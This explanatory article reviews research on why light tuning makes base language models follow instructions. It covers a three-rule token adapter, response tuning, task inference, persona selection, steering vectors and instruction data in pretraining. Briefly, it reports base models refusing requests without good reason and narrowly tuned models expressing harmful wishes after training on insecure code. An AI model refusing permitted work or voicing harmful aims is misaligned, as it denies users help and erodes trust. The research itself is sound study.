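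Across 11 tests, Llama-2-70B averaged 33.8% alone and 57.9% with help from the 7-billion-parameter chat model, which averaged only 42.5% itself. The official 70-billion-parameter chat model scored 56.7%. The small model could therefore help without having the answers, which shows that much of what tuning adds is independent of a model's knowledge. But it had gone through full instruction tuning and also determined where each answer ended, so the result doesn't show that a few rules could capture what tuning adds.

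For difficult reasoning, the choice of tokens seems to depend heavily on context. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (*Sparse but Critical*, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on maths by reinforcement learning. The two models assigned almost the same probabilities at over 98% of positions. The team then had the base model write solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two differed substantially. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens, about 38 per solution, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the level of the trained model.

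No fixed list of words would have achieved this, because what mattered was a word's role in the solution, as in Hewitt and colleagues' chess comparison. For example, "the" was among the most common tokens at the positions where the models differed, but the models agreed at most of its occurrences. Reasoning may therefore need changes that are few but complicated. Hewitt and colleagues tried to write the changes by hand to test whether basic instruction following needs only simple ones.

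### The three rules

Their adapter is a *product of experts*, which combines two models by multiplying the probabilities they assign to each possible next token. For a token *w* after the text *x*, the combined probability is

$$p_a(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here p_base is the base model and p_rules is the model defined by the rules. *Z(x)* is the sum of the same product over the whole vocabulary, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. A token becomes likely only if both models give it a reasonably high probability, whereas with an average, a high probability from either model would be enough.

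Each rule gives every token a score, which is zero if the rule does not apply to it. The scores for a token add up to a total *r(w, x)*, and the rule model turns these totals into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each total and rescaling. The rescaling cancels out in the product, which leaves

$$p_a(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; e^{r(w,x)}}{\sum_{v} p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x)\; e^{r(v,x)}}$$

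A score of +1 therefore multiplies a token's probability by about 2.7 relative to tokens with a score of zero, and a score of −4 divides it by about 55. The table lists all the scores in the paper.

| Rule | Tokens | Score | Relative effect on probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | End-of-sequence token | 15 × length / 250 | Multiplied by 1 at the start, by 20 at 50 tokens and by 163,000 at 200 |
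| Fixed token changes | Left angle bracket (with or without a space before it), vertical bar | −4 | Divided by 55 |
| Fixed token changes | "I" (with or without a space before it) | −5 | Divided by 148 |
| Fixed token changes | "We", "What" | −3 | Divided by 20 |
| Fixed token changes | "should" | −6 | Divided by 403 |
| Fixed token changes | Asterisk, hyphen, run of spaces, one hash sign, two hash signs, newline, exclamation mark | +1 | Multiplied by 2.7 |
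| Repetition | Any token already used in the response | −1.5 | Divided by 4.5 |

The length in the stopping rule is the number of tokens in the response so far. Hewitt added this rule because base models "tend to go on and on", and the end-of-sequence token rarely becomes the most likely choice early enough.

The fixed changes apply at every position, whatever the user asked. The angle bracket and the vertical bar belong to the chat template's tags, which the base model tends to copy instead of answering. Hewitt and colleagues found that the base model also used words such as "I", "We" and "should" to refuse requests without good reason. The positive scores encourage headings and lists, and the exclamation mark is "for positivity", according to a comment in the code.

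Hewitt found the need for the repetition rule more curious. During development, the base model often wrote a reasonable first sentence and then produced variations on it, instead of adding anything useful or finishing. The penalty applies only once per token, however often the token has appeared. Under greedy decoding, and with no other scores involved, the model still reuses a token if the base model gives it at least 4.5 times the probability of the most likely unused one. Common words such as "the" can therefore recur where the grammar requires them.

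### When does the adapted model stop?

A worked example shows how gradually the stopping rule takes effect. Suppose that the base model gives the end-of-sequence token a probability of 0.001 at some point, and that no other token has a score. If the stopping score is *s*, the adapted probability is

$$\frac{0.001\,e^{s}}{0.999 + 0.001\,e^{s}}$$

| Response length | Score | Adapted probability of stopping |
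|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 0 | 0.001 |
| 50 tokens | 3 | 0.02 |
| 100 tokens | 6 | 0.29 |
| 150 tokens | 9 | 0.89 |
| 200 tokens | 12 | 0.99 |

Under greedy decoding, the model stops once the end-of-sequence token becomes more likely than any other. If the base model's most likely next token had a probability of 0.5, the model would stop at about 104 tokens.

The rule makes stopping more likely in general, and the base model, which already has some information about where texts end, determines the exact place. In the middle of a sentence, the base model might give the end-of-sequence token a probability of one in 100 million. Even the maximum score of 15, which multiplies the probability by about 3.3 million, would then be too small to stop the model. After a complete sentence, stopping is much more likely, so a moderate score is enough.

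### How well does it work?

Hewitt and colleagues tested the adapted Llama-2-7B on AlpacaEval against the same five LIMA-tuned copies as in their other experiments. They also removed each rule in turn.

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Win rate against instruction tuning |
|---|---|
| Base model without rules | 2.4% ± 0.14 |
| All three rules | 24.4% ± 0.40 |
| Without the stopping rule | 10.4% ± 0.30 |
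| Without the repetition penalty | 14.3% ± 0.58 |
| Without the fixed token changes | 16.3% ± 0.25 |

With all three rules, the model did about as well as after training on school maths, which was the best single task for Llama-2-7B at 23.7%. The rules closed about 46% of the gap between the base model and 50%, compared with about 86% for response tuning. The standard deviations reflect only differences between the five opponents, since the adapter isn't trained.

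Removing any one rule caused a large drop. The three drops add up to 32 points, but all the rules together gain only 22, so the rules must reinforce each other. This makes sense because a good answer has to both stop on time and avoid repetition.

The stopping and repetition rules alone produced nearly two thirds of the full gain, raising the win rate to 16.3%. Neither rule has much to do with being an assistant, so much of the base model's low score seems to come from repetition and failure to stop. Consistent with this, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored well on MT-Bench with a repetition penalty and no examples.

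The adapted model's answers are often relevant but not good. Hewitt and colleagues print three examples, which they did not select for quality. Asked to explain kickball, the model compared the game to baseball and described how to score, which they consider a good answer. Asked for actors who started their careers on Broadway, it introduced a list of actors but then listed shows and films. Asked how the US states got their names, it began a general description of the country and its early settlers. The model could give many answers like the last two and still have a 24% win rate against a weak chatbot.

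### Does the code match the description?

According to the paper, the repetition rule penalises words already used in the response. But the published code begins collecting used tokens immediately after the user tag, so it also penalises every token in the user's instruction and in the assistant tag.

This could matter a lot, because copying or rephrasing the question is one of the base model's typical failures, and the penalty may work partly by preventing it. Removing the rule lowers the win rate by about 10 points, but this removes the penalties on the instruction and the response together, so the test can't show how much each contributes. A run that starts the count after the assistant tag would separate them, but Hewitt and colleagues don't report one.

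The wider penalty also suppresses words that the answer usually needs. In an answer about kickball, the word "kickball" starts with its probability divided by 4.5. The penalty also applies to the newline, because the template places one on each side of the assistant tag. The newline's bonus of +1, meant to encourage lists and paragraphs, therefore becomes a penalty of 0.5 before the answer begins.

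The code differs from the paper in two smaller ways. It gives "What" a score of −5 instead of −3. Its stopping score also falls back to zero at 250 tokens. Hewitt and colleagues note this error in the code and add that every response ended before then.

None of this weakens the paper's main conclusion, and the penalty on the instruction's words arguably strengthens it. The stopping rule and the fixed token changes do not depend on the instruction. The repetition rule, as coded, uses the instruction only to make the words in it less likely. Nothing in the adapter connects a question about kickball with the rules of the game, so that connection must come from the base model.

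### Rules made for one model

The handwritten rules still depended on data. Hewitt and colleagues adjusted the list of tokens and the scores by testing the model on their 56 validation instructions, which they kept separate from AlpacaEval to avoid fitting the rules to the test. But someone who studies a model's failures and corrects them one by one is doing some of the work of training. The finished adapter is simple, but it might still be hard to find without a person who can recognise a good answer.

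The rules are also specific to Llama-2-7B and one chat template. Another base model might avoid answering in other ways, and a template with different tags would require different penalties. Hewitt and colleagues did not report results for OLMo-7B-Feb2024 with rules like these, although they used that model in their fine-tuning experiments. OLMo is more informative than Llama-2-7B about whether pretraining had already taught instruction following, because its developers did not intentionally include instruction data.

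Some scores would clearly do harm outside a general helpfulness test. Dividing the probability of "I" by 148 makes it hard for the model to write a personal letter, and the penalty on the left angle bracket interferes with web pages and with code that compares two numbers. A fine-tuned model can learn to avoid "I" in refusals and still use it in letters, but the adapter can't make that distinction, which is one reason to expect a limit on how well fixed rules can work.

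### Does fine-tuning make the same change?

The adapter shows that a simple change is enough, but fine-tuning may work differently. In his summary of the paper, Hewitt calls the adapter a constructive proof that some simple operations can produce instruction following. He asks whether single-task fine-tuning teaches a model the adapter's rules and answers "Probably not".

Fine-tuning could teach the model some of the changes that the rules make. Training on poems, recipes or maths solutions should make the model more likely to stop and less likely to copy the template's tags. But training on chess games should do the same, so these changes are not enough if the model also learns a habit that overrides the user's request.

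Measurements of fine-tuned models suggest that training changes more than a short list of rules would. Zhao and colleagues compared Mistral-7B-v0.2's next-token probabilities before and after adaptation, using 25 question-answer pairs. With URIAL's prompt, the probabilities differed substantially from the base model's only for the first few tokens of an answer. Fine-tuning on three examples changed them throughout the answer, and fine-tuning on 4,000 changed them more. Huan and colleagues, and later the Qwen Pilot Team, found that fine-tuning on written solutions changed models much more than reinforcement learning did.

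Even if fine-tuning changes a model's output a lot, a small part of that change may account for most of the instruction following. Two tests that Hewitt and colleagues did not run could show whether this is so. The first would measure whether models trained on poems or maths raise the probability of stopping and lower the probabilities of the tags and of repeated words. The second would remove these changes and check whether the model still follows instructions.

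### Fixing the first two tokens

An even smaller change can have a large effect on reasoning. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed only the first two tokens of a base model's response and let the model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the first token was a full stop followed by two newlines, and the second was "Okay". This opening raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained with reinforcement learning. Qwen3-14B improved from 72% to 87% when its response began with "Alright" and a comma.

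To find these openings, Wang and colleagues started with 20 candidates that each base model was already likely to produce. They had the model answer 30 maths problems several times with each candidate and kept the one that led to the most consistent answers, without checking whether the answers were right. Reinforcement learning also made the selected openings more likely, raising the probability from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B.

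The cue's position mattered. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the first or second paragraph of a response, accuracy was about 70%. At the third to sixth paragraphs, it was between 23% and 30%, below the 38% the model reached without any insertion in this experiment. Greater length did not explain the benefit, because some openings produced responses about twice as long as those from the selected cue but gave worse results than no cue.

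These experiments measure reasoning on maths and code, not general instruction following, but they show why such a small change can have so large an effect. A model can learn from its training data to associate a single opening word with reasoning. "Okay" opened 83% of the artificial reasoning examples in Olmo-3-7B's *mid-training* data, a selected set of texts used late in pretraining. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and repeated this stage of training. When responses started with "Chicken" instead of "Okay", the resulting model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data.

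## Why does the right answer appear when it was never taught?

Neither response tuning nor training on poems teaches a model to answer a request for a recipe, so most of that ability must come from pretraining. Researchers have proposed several explanations for how tuning brings it out.

### Ranking answers without writing them

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a base model may already give the right response a higher probability than other good responses, but give some text that isn't a response at all a higher probability still. They call the first half of this idea the *response ranking capability*. Take two instruction-response pairs, (*x*, *y*) and (*x′*, *y′*), independently from a dataset. A model has the capability for these pairs if

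$$p_\theta(y \mid x) > p_\theta(y' \mid x)$$

If a user asks for a tiramisu recipe, for example, the recipe has to be more probable than advice on carbon offsets. Both probabilities can be tiny, so this condition can hold for a model that would never write either text.

Hewitt and colleagues measured how often it holds for pairs from Alpaca's training data. The figure was 80.4% for the base version of Llama-2-7B and 77.4% after instruction tuning on LIMA. For OLMo-7B-Feb2024, it was 74.5% before tuning and 74.3% after. Instruction tuning greatly changed what these models wrote but did not make them better at this kind of ranking.

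The test is easy because guessing would score 50% and two random instructions usually concern different topics. A model can pass by giving a higher probability to text on the same subject as the request. A restaurant review that praises the tiramisu would probably also get a higher probability than the advice on carbon offsets, even though it isn't a recipe.

Response length also distorts the score. Every additional token lowers a text's probability, so a ten-word response will usually be more probable than a long essay, whichever fits the request. The right response is the shorter one in about half of all pairs, so this effect pulls the score toward 50%. If length alone decided 40% of the comparisons and the model ranked all the others correctly, it would score 80%, about the figure for Llama-2-7B. The base models may therefore match responses to requests better than their scores suggest.

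One remedy is to average the log-probability over the tokens of each response, as Li (2026) did in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*. Another would be to compare the probability of the same response after its own instruction and after a different one.

Li also used a harder test, in which both responses answer the same prompt, so the topic gives little help in picking the better one. Among Qwen2.5 models, the share of correct rankings rose with model size and with instruction tuning. So tuning may add little to a model's ability to match a response with its topic, but it seems to help the model tell a good answer from a worse one.

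Probability is also a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) tested Qwen and Olmo models on six benchmarks and found that a model's more probable answers to the same prompt were not consistently more correct. On IFEval, which checks exact compliance with instructions, base models' more probable responses were less likely to comply, while tuned models showed a small positive correlation between probability and compliance. Length may again be part of the reason, because some IFEval instructions demand long responses. The paper also cites earlier findings that searching for the most probable text often produces repetition. This fits the second half of Hewitt and colleagues' idea, that the texts a base model ranks as most probable include some that answer nothing.

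### From ranking to answering

If tuning pushed such texts down and left the order of the real responses alone, a model that ranks well would start to answer well. Suppose that it multiplies the base model's probability by a factor *g(y)* that depends only on the response:

$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, g(y)}{Z(x)}$$

*Z(x)* rescales the result and is the same for every response to a given request. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another gives

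$$\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(y' \mid x)} = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(y' \mid x)} \cdot \frac{g(y)}{g(y')}$$

If both texts are good responses and receive the same factor, the last fraction is 1 and their order does not change. The table shows this with invented log-probabilities for a tiramisu request. Multiplying a probability by a factor adds the factor's logarithm to the log-probability, which here is 30 for each response and 0 for the repeated question.

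| Possible continuation | Before tuning | After tuning, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| The recipe | −60 | −30 |
| A response to another instruction | −75 | −45 |
| The question repeated | −40 | −40 |

Before tuning, the repeated question is about 485 million times (*e* to the power of 20) as probable as the recipe. Afterwards, the recipe is about 22,000 times as probable as the repeated question. The recipe also keeps its lead of 15 over the wrong response, although tuning never linked it to the request. Rescaling subtracts the same number from all three values, so it cannot change their order. An increase of less than 20 would have left the repeated question the most probable.

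Bayes' rule shows when response tuning would have exactly this effect. The probability of a response given an instruction is proportional to *p(y)*, how common the response is in general, times *p(x | y)*, how likely this instruction is to come before that response. Response tuning teaches a new *p(y)*. If it leaves *p(x | y)* as it was in the base model, then

$$g(y) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

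A text gets a large factor if it resembles an assistant's answer and a small one if it only repeats a question. Real training may not satisfy this assumption, because it changes parameters that the model uses for everything.

The factor will not be exactly the same for all good responses either. In the example, the wrong response would become more likely than the recipe if its log-probability rose by more than 45 while the recipe's rose by 30. Such reversals should be rare between answers on different topics, where the base model gives one a much higher probability than the other, and more common between two versions of the same answer.

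Results from An and colleagues fit this expectation. On a test that splits each instruction into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 69% of the requirements after response tuning on Alpaca and 77% after instruction tuning. Gemma-2-9B met 74% and 79%. One instruction asked for five exam questions, each followed by keywords separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model wrote suitable questions and got only the details wrong, putting the keywords first and separating them with commas.

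An and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn which requests to refuse from responses alone. They added 100, 200 or 500 refusals to 1,000 ordinary responses and left out the unsafe requests that had prompted them. The resulting models refused unsafe requests much more often than models trained without refusals, and with enough examples they refused them almost as often as models trained on full pairs. They did not refuse harmless requests noticeably more often, as they would have if they had only learned that refusals are common. The training refusals explained the policy behind them, which probably gave the base model something to match with a request.

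### Poems don't fit this explanation

Reweighting is a natural explanation of response tuning, because the training responses are the kind of text that users want. But in single-task training, the responses may all be poems. Suppose a poem about tiramisu starts at −80 in the example above. If training adds 30 to every poem, this one rises to −50, which is still below the repeated question. If training adds 50, it rises above the repeated question. The recipe stays at −60 in either case, so the model should keep repeating questions or start writing poems, but Hewitt and colleagues' poem-trained models usually did neither.

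The account could still hold if the factor favors features that poems share with other answers, such as ending and not copying the request. Training on poems would then make the recipe more likely too. The three-rule adapter shows that roughly similar changes are enough to produce some instruction following in Llama-2-7B. But chess games also have these features, so training on chess must have failed for another reason, perhaps the predictable openings.

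A model can also improve without any example text to imitate. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) trained base models on maths problems by reinforcement learning, with the model's own confidence as the only reward. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored below 10% on every test that used a chat template and often wrote repetitive nonsense. Training sharply reduced the nonsense and substantially raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. The 3-billion-parameter version's win rate also rose.

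After ten training steps, the smaller model's score on a set of competition-style maths problems rose from 9.0% to 36.8%. Ten steps are unlikely to teach a model that much mathematics. Training probably made the usable answers the model could already write more likely than nonsensical ones, as reweighting would.

### Does tuning change which task the model infers?

Another account starts from the different kinds of text in which a request can appear, only some of which go on to answer it. The probability of a response combines these possibilities:

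$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_t p(t \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, t)$$

Here *t* is the kind of text, or the task. Tuning would mainly change *p(t | x)*, the probability of each task given the request, and leave how the model does each task unchanged. For example, suppose a base model gives a 5% probability to "a request followed by its answer". If tuning multiplies the odds by 100, that probability becomes 84%, and the model will usually write the answer, which it could already do before tuning.

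This account explains the poem case better. Training on titles and poems makes two descriptions of the task more probable, "write a poem" and "do what the request asks". For a new title, both lead to a poem. For a question about state names, the first fits badly, so the model follows the second. The style of the training task should therefore appear when a request resembles the training inputs and fade when it doesn't. Hewitt and colleagues observed this pattern in their maths-trained model.

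Chess is again hard to explain. The model fine-tuned on chess answered a question about state names with chess moves, even though the question looks nothing like the pairs of player ratings in its training inputs. If it had inferred the task from the content of the request, it should have gone back to behaving like a base model. Perhaps the chat template was the cue, since the same tags surrounded every training input and every test question.

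*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) showed that a template can be a strong cue, at least for how models talk about themselves. Eight instruction-tuned models answered questions such as "What does it feel like to be you?" with and without their usual template. They gave disclaimers, such as that an AI has no feelings, in 53% of answers with the template and 36% without it. The corresponding base models gave disclaimers in 12% of their answers.

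Maczan also compared the models' *activations*, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each token at each layer. Averaged over many answers, an instruction-tuned model's activations without its template were 38% of the way from the base model's activations to the tuned model's activations with the template. Much of the difference between a base model and a chat model therefore depended on the tags in the prompt. However, these averages mix everything that differs between the conditions, and the questions were about the models themselves rather than ordinary tasks.

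If tuning works by changing the task the model infers, it should matter most while the model reads the request. If it works by making certain words more likely, it should also matter while the model writes. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested this by fine-tuning 18 models with LoRA, whose added matrices can be switched on and off within a single response. On six tasks, LoRA kept 83% of its benefit when active only for the input tokens, and 12% when active only for the answer tokens.

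This is weaker evidence for task inference than it looks, because the tasks had fixed correct answers, which can be very short. A model predicts the first token of its answer while processing the last token of the input. If the answer is a single label, changes that start after the input come too late to affect it. Repeating the experiment with poem-trained or response-tuned models and long answers would be much more informative.

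### Does tuning select a character?

People wrote most of the text that models train on, and much of it quotes or describes other people. To predict such text, a model has to represent what different kinds of people would say. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic argue that tuning selects one of these characters, the helpful Assistant, and refines it. To predict the effect of training on a response *y* to a request *x*, they propose asking "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" Training should make the Assistant more like that character.

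Someone who writes a poem on request would presumably also give a recipe on request. The responses in LIMA read as if a patient, knowledgeable person wrote them, and one would expect such a person to answer other questions too. A list of chess moves has no obvious speaker, so the rule gives no reason to expect training on chess to make a model helpful. But all of these interpretations were made after the results were known, and an idea as flexible as "character" can fit many outcomes.

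Some direct evidence suggests that base models already represent something like the Assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three instruction-tuned models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each role. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the main ways these averages differed. In all three models, the largest difference ran from fantastical or dramatic characters to roles such as reviewer, analyst and consultant, with the default Assistant close to the latter. They then subtracted the average of the roles from the average for the Assistant and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

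Next, they took the axis from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions. This technique, called *steering*, changes a model's behaviour without changing its parameters. The base models completed each opening, such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as", 400 times at each steering strength. With stronger steering, the speakers in the completions were more often therapists or consultants and less often people with a religious or spiritual purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful.

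So a direction that marks the Assistant in a tuned model already corresponds to helpful people in the base model. But the experiment measured only how the models described a speaker, not whether a steered base model would answer a request for a recipe, which the persona account requires.

Lu and colleagues also found that the main differences between roles were nearly identical in the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B. But the base model processed answers that the tuned model had written while playing the roles, so its activations could have reflected obvious differences between the texts. The result does not show that the base model would create the same characters by itself.

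The persona account also has trouble explaining some failures of narrow training. The mT5 model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another answered "True" almost every time it was asked to translate a sentence into German. A character who makes such judgements correctly would not do this. The task-inference account can explain the result more easily, because on that account the model has come to treat every input as the same task.

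Still, the two accounts overlap, because one thing a model can infer from a text is which character is speaking. They differ mainly in which changes they predict will spread beyond the training task. If tuning selects a character, traits that tend to occur together in people should change together, even if they are unrelated to the task. As evidence, Marks and colleagues cite cases where narrow training on insecure code made models express harmful wishes in unrelated conversations.

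They are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour their account covers. They also warn that the published examples from model internals may include too many features kept from pretraining, because these may be easier to interpret than features acquired during tuning.

### The same push for every input

The different kinds of training could also work because they all change a model in partly the same simple way. Gröger and colleagues offer the most detailed evidence on how simple an effective change can be. For an input *x*, they compared a model's activations *h* at each layer before and after tuning and split the difference into two parts:

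$$h_{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_{\text{base}}(x) = \text{average difference} + \text{remainder}(x)$$

The average is one vector per layer that is the same for every input, and the remainder varies with the input. They then split the output of LoRA's added matrices in the same way and ran the tuned models with only one of the two parts. The table shows how much of the benefit of tuning remained, averaged over 18 models.

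| What the tuning taught | Average only | Remainder only |
|---|---|---|
| 17 knowledge, reasoning and classification tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Answering in a certain language, persona or format | 88% | 33% |
| Applying a simple rule, such as copying the input | 92% | 57% |
| An arbitrary cipher or lookup table | 74% | 26% |

Three of the 18 models were base models. With the average alone, they kept 85% of the benefit on the 17 tasks, the same as the models overall. The average preserved the least benefit on ciphers and lookup tables, which a model cannot have learned in pretraining.

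The first row also shows that the average is not strictly necessary, since the remainder kept 61% without it. Two other ways of removing the average left 84% and 75%. Gröger and colleagues also report that tuning moved different inputs in very similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.91 to the average. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because LoRA matrices with random numbers reached 0.84 on the same tasks.

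They then trained the fixed part directly, by learning one vector per layer and adding it at every position. Across the 17 tasks, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA reached 74.5%, and on one of the models it trained about 200 times as many parameters. The vector is the same for every question, so any difference between answers must come from the original model. This is the clearest evidence that tuning can bring out an ability without teaching the link between particular inputs and answers.

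Unlike the fixed factor in the reweighting account, a fixed vector can affect the output differently depending on the request, because later layers combine it with that request's activations. The same vector can make a recipe more likely after one request and a poem more likely after another. This could be why training on poems doesn't necessarily make poems more likely after every request.

Adding a fixed vector works only if the model already has the ability. Gröger and colleagues repeated the training on 15 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, from early pretraining to the finished chat model. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, a fixed vector already raised accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86%. On science questions and several other kinds of task, the tuned models did no better than always giving the most common answer until about 105 billion tokens. At 9 billion tokens, LoRA could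 get the model to write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while a fixed vector could do so for only 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens, the two did about equally well.

However, the average in these experiments is shared across inputs to one task, not across tasks. Gröger and colleagues trained a separate vector for each task and found signs that each vector is specific to its task. They could typically turn a trained vector by up to 34 degrees before it lost more than a tenth of its effect. When they turned a vector that taught a language, persona or format toward the vector for another such behaviour, it lost that much after only 13 degrees. If training on poems and training on maths share a component that makes a model follow instructions, it is probably only one part of what each training run changes. In the maps by Harada and colleagues, models trained on different datasets moved toward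 a common region, which suggests that such a component exists but doesn't show what it does.

Prompting seems to work differently from fine-tuning. When Gröger and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt instead of tuning the model, the change in activations depended more on the input, and the average change was almost at right angles to the one LoRA produced. A base model that answers requests after seeing example responses may therefore reach the same behaviour as a response-tuned model through different changes in activations.

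Researchers also know little about how a model turns a request into such an internal state. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) calls how models represent and process instructions an open question, and notes that the vectors in earlier studies result from a computation whose steps are unknown. A steering vector that works on some inputs can also fail or have the opposite effect on others, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out. In Gröger and colleagues' comparison, trained vectors produced the intended behaviour 68% of the time, compared with only 17% for the best method of extracting a vector from existing activations. Lu and colleagues extracted the Assistant Axis from existing activations, so even if it failed to make a base model answer questions, some other fixed vector might succeed.

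An experiment with Hewitt and colleagues' datasets could settle much of this. Researchers would train one fixed vector per layer on the poems, another on the maths problems and a third on the recipes. They would then add the average of the three at each layer of an untuned model and give the model other kinds of requests. If the model answered them, a shared component would be enough to explain single-task training. If each vector worked alone but their average did not, the tasks would have to be producing instruction following in different ways.

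## Did pretraining already include instruction data?

A base model whose pretraining data included instructions with responses is already partly instruction-tuned, so it is less surprising when a little extra training makes it helpful. Hewitt and colleagues raised this objection themselves in 2024 and noted that including such data in pretraining was becoming common. The developers of several open models now document doing so. The older OLMo model that Hewitt and colleagues tested probably had no instruction data added on purpose, but nobody outside Meta can tell whether Llama-2-7B did.

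### Where instruction-like text comes from

Much of the instruction data in pretraining is ordinary writing that puts questions next to answers, such as forum threads, manuals and exam papers. An and colleagues suggest that models may learn how to respond to instructions from Stack Exchange threads, which many pretraining datasets include. Most of LIMA's examples come from such websites, so a base model may have trained on some of these answers together with their questions. That could help it connect those answers to their questions, but not to the different instructions in AlpacaEval.

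Pretraining data may also include chat transcripts, because people have posted chatbot answers online since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and web crawlers collect them. These transcripts would resemble instruction-tuning data more than forum threads do, since each pairs a request with an assistant's reply. Newer models are more exposed to them. The data for Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's 2025 model, include mathematical web pages collected up to September 2024 and PDF documents up to December 2024. It is unclear how many chat transcripts such collections contain.

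Finally, developers add instruction datasets deliberately, usually in mid-training.

Only the last two sources make the findings much less surprising. An and colleagues already think models learn from forum threads during pretraining, so finding such threads in the data would support their explanation. But a model that has trained on millions of assistant replies has already had a form of the training that response tuning was meant to leave out.

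### What the OLMo experiments rule out

Hewitt and colleagues chose OLMo-7B-Feb2024 as a second model because its developers had not intentionally included instruction data in pretraining. Response tuning worked about as well on it as on Llama-2-7B, so the effect doesn't require deliberately added instruction data.

An and colleagues also tried response tuning on OLMo-7B, and the resulting model won 37% of comparisons with an instruction-tuned copy. They don't say which responses they trained it on. Their four main models, whose pretraining data are not public, won between 35% and 46%, depending on the model and the dataset. If hidden instruction data caused the effect in those four models, OLMo should have gained much more from instruction-response pairs than from responses alone, and its win rate should have been well below theirs. Its win rate was near the low end of their range but within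 it.

On this point, An and colleagues rely on Hewitt and colleagues, who rely on a public GitHub exchange about OLMo's data. An and colleagues write that OLMo's developers have confirmed that the data contain no text in their chat template. Hewitt and colleagues say only that nobody included instruction data intentionally, so the data could still include forum threads and stray chat transcripts. OLMo's pretraining data are public, so researchers could count both, but neither study reports doing so.

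Another result from An and colleagues is consistent with almost any explanation. On average across three datasets, people accepted 84% of answers from response-tuned Gemma-2-2B and 90% from response-tuned Gemma-2-9B. An and colleagues think that larger models with more pretraining become better at processing instructions. But the larger model was trained on 8 trillion tokens and the smaller one on 2 trillion, so the larger model's training data probably also included more forum threads, more transcripts and more of any instruction data that Google had added.

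### What developers now add

Later OLMo models can't serve as the same kind of control. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the next generation, introduced a data mix for the last phase of pretraining. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the pool for that mix contained 17 billion tokens of FLAN's instruction data in 57 million documents.

Olmo 3 went further. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives a full breakdown of the 100 billion tokens used in its mid-training, summarised here by type.

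| Type of data | Share of tokens | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with responses | 6.1% | 16 million |
| Artificial questions and answers | 13.9% | 128 million |
| Written-out reasoning | 8.3% | 3 million |
| Artificial maths data | 19.2% | 35 million |
| Code | 20.0% | 28 million |
| Web pages and PDFs | 32.5% | 25 million |

The first three rows make up more than a quarter of the mix. Most of the instruction data again came from FLAN, but 1.45 million documents came from the dataset used to instruction-tune Tülu 3, an earlier Allen Institute model. Response tuning on LIMA would add about a thousand examples to a model that has already trained on some 16 million documents that pair instructions with responses.

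The developers of Olmo 3 included instruction and reasoning data to prepare the model for later tuning. To test a candidate dataset, they continued training on 5 billion tokens from it and 5 billion tokens of web text, then compared the result with training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. They also trained models on trial versions of the whole mix, instruction-tuned them and measured their performance. The developers therefore chose the final mix partly for how well the base model responds to tuning, so if a small amount of fine-tuning makes Olmo 3 follow instructions, that is roughly what they intended.

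Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* describes a similar case, a model with 3 billion parameters. The final stage of its pretraining, from 10 trillion to 11.1 trillion tokens, included instruction and reasoning datasets as part of the 13% devoted to maths. A mid-training stage with 140 billion tokens of reasoning data followed, which Hugging Face counts as post-training, whereas the Allen Institute counts mid-training as part of making the base model. The name "base model" therefore no longer shows how much instruction data a model has trained on, and both of these base models had trained on at least some.

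Mid-training data can also determine which behavior a small nudge elicits, as the experiment with "okay" and "chicken" showed for Olmo 3. A similar experiment with instruction data could show how much of today's implicit instruction tuning depends on mid-training.

### Base models behave differently

Developers of many other models don't publish their data, but a model's behaviour can provide clues. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight base models on tasks that require *tool calls*, which are structured requests for a program to do something, such as look up the weather. In the first setup, each base model received the chat template of the model's tuned version, and a program read the tool calls in that version's format. In the second, a plain-text prompt replaced the template. It listed the tools and explained how to call them, but didn't show a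 solved task. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded on one test with several rounds of tool calls.

| Model | Base, chat template | Base, plain-text prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.0% | 2.2% | 23.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 32.8% | 78.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0% | 8.3% | 31.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.0% | 13.2% | 33.6% |
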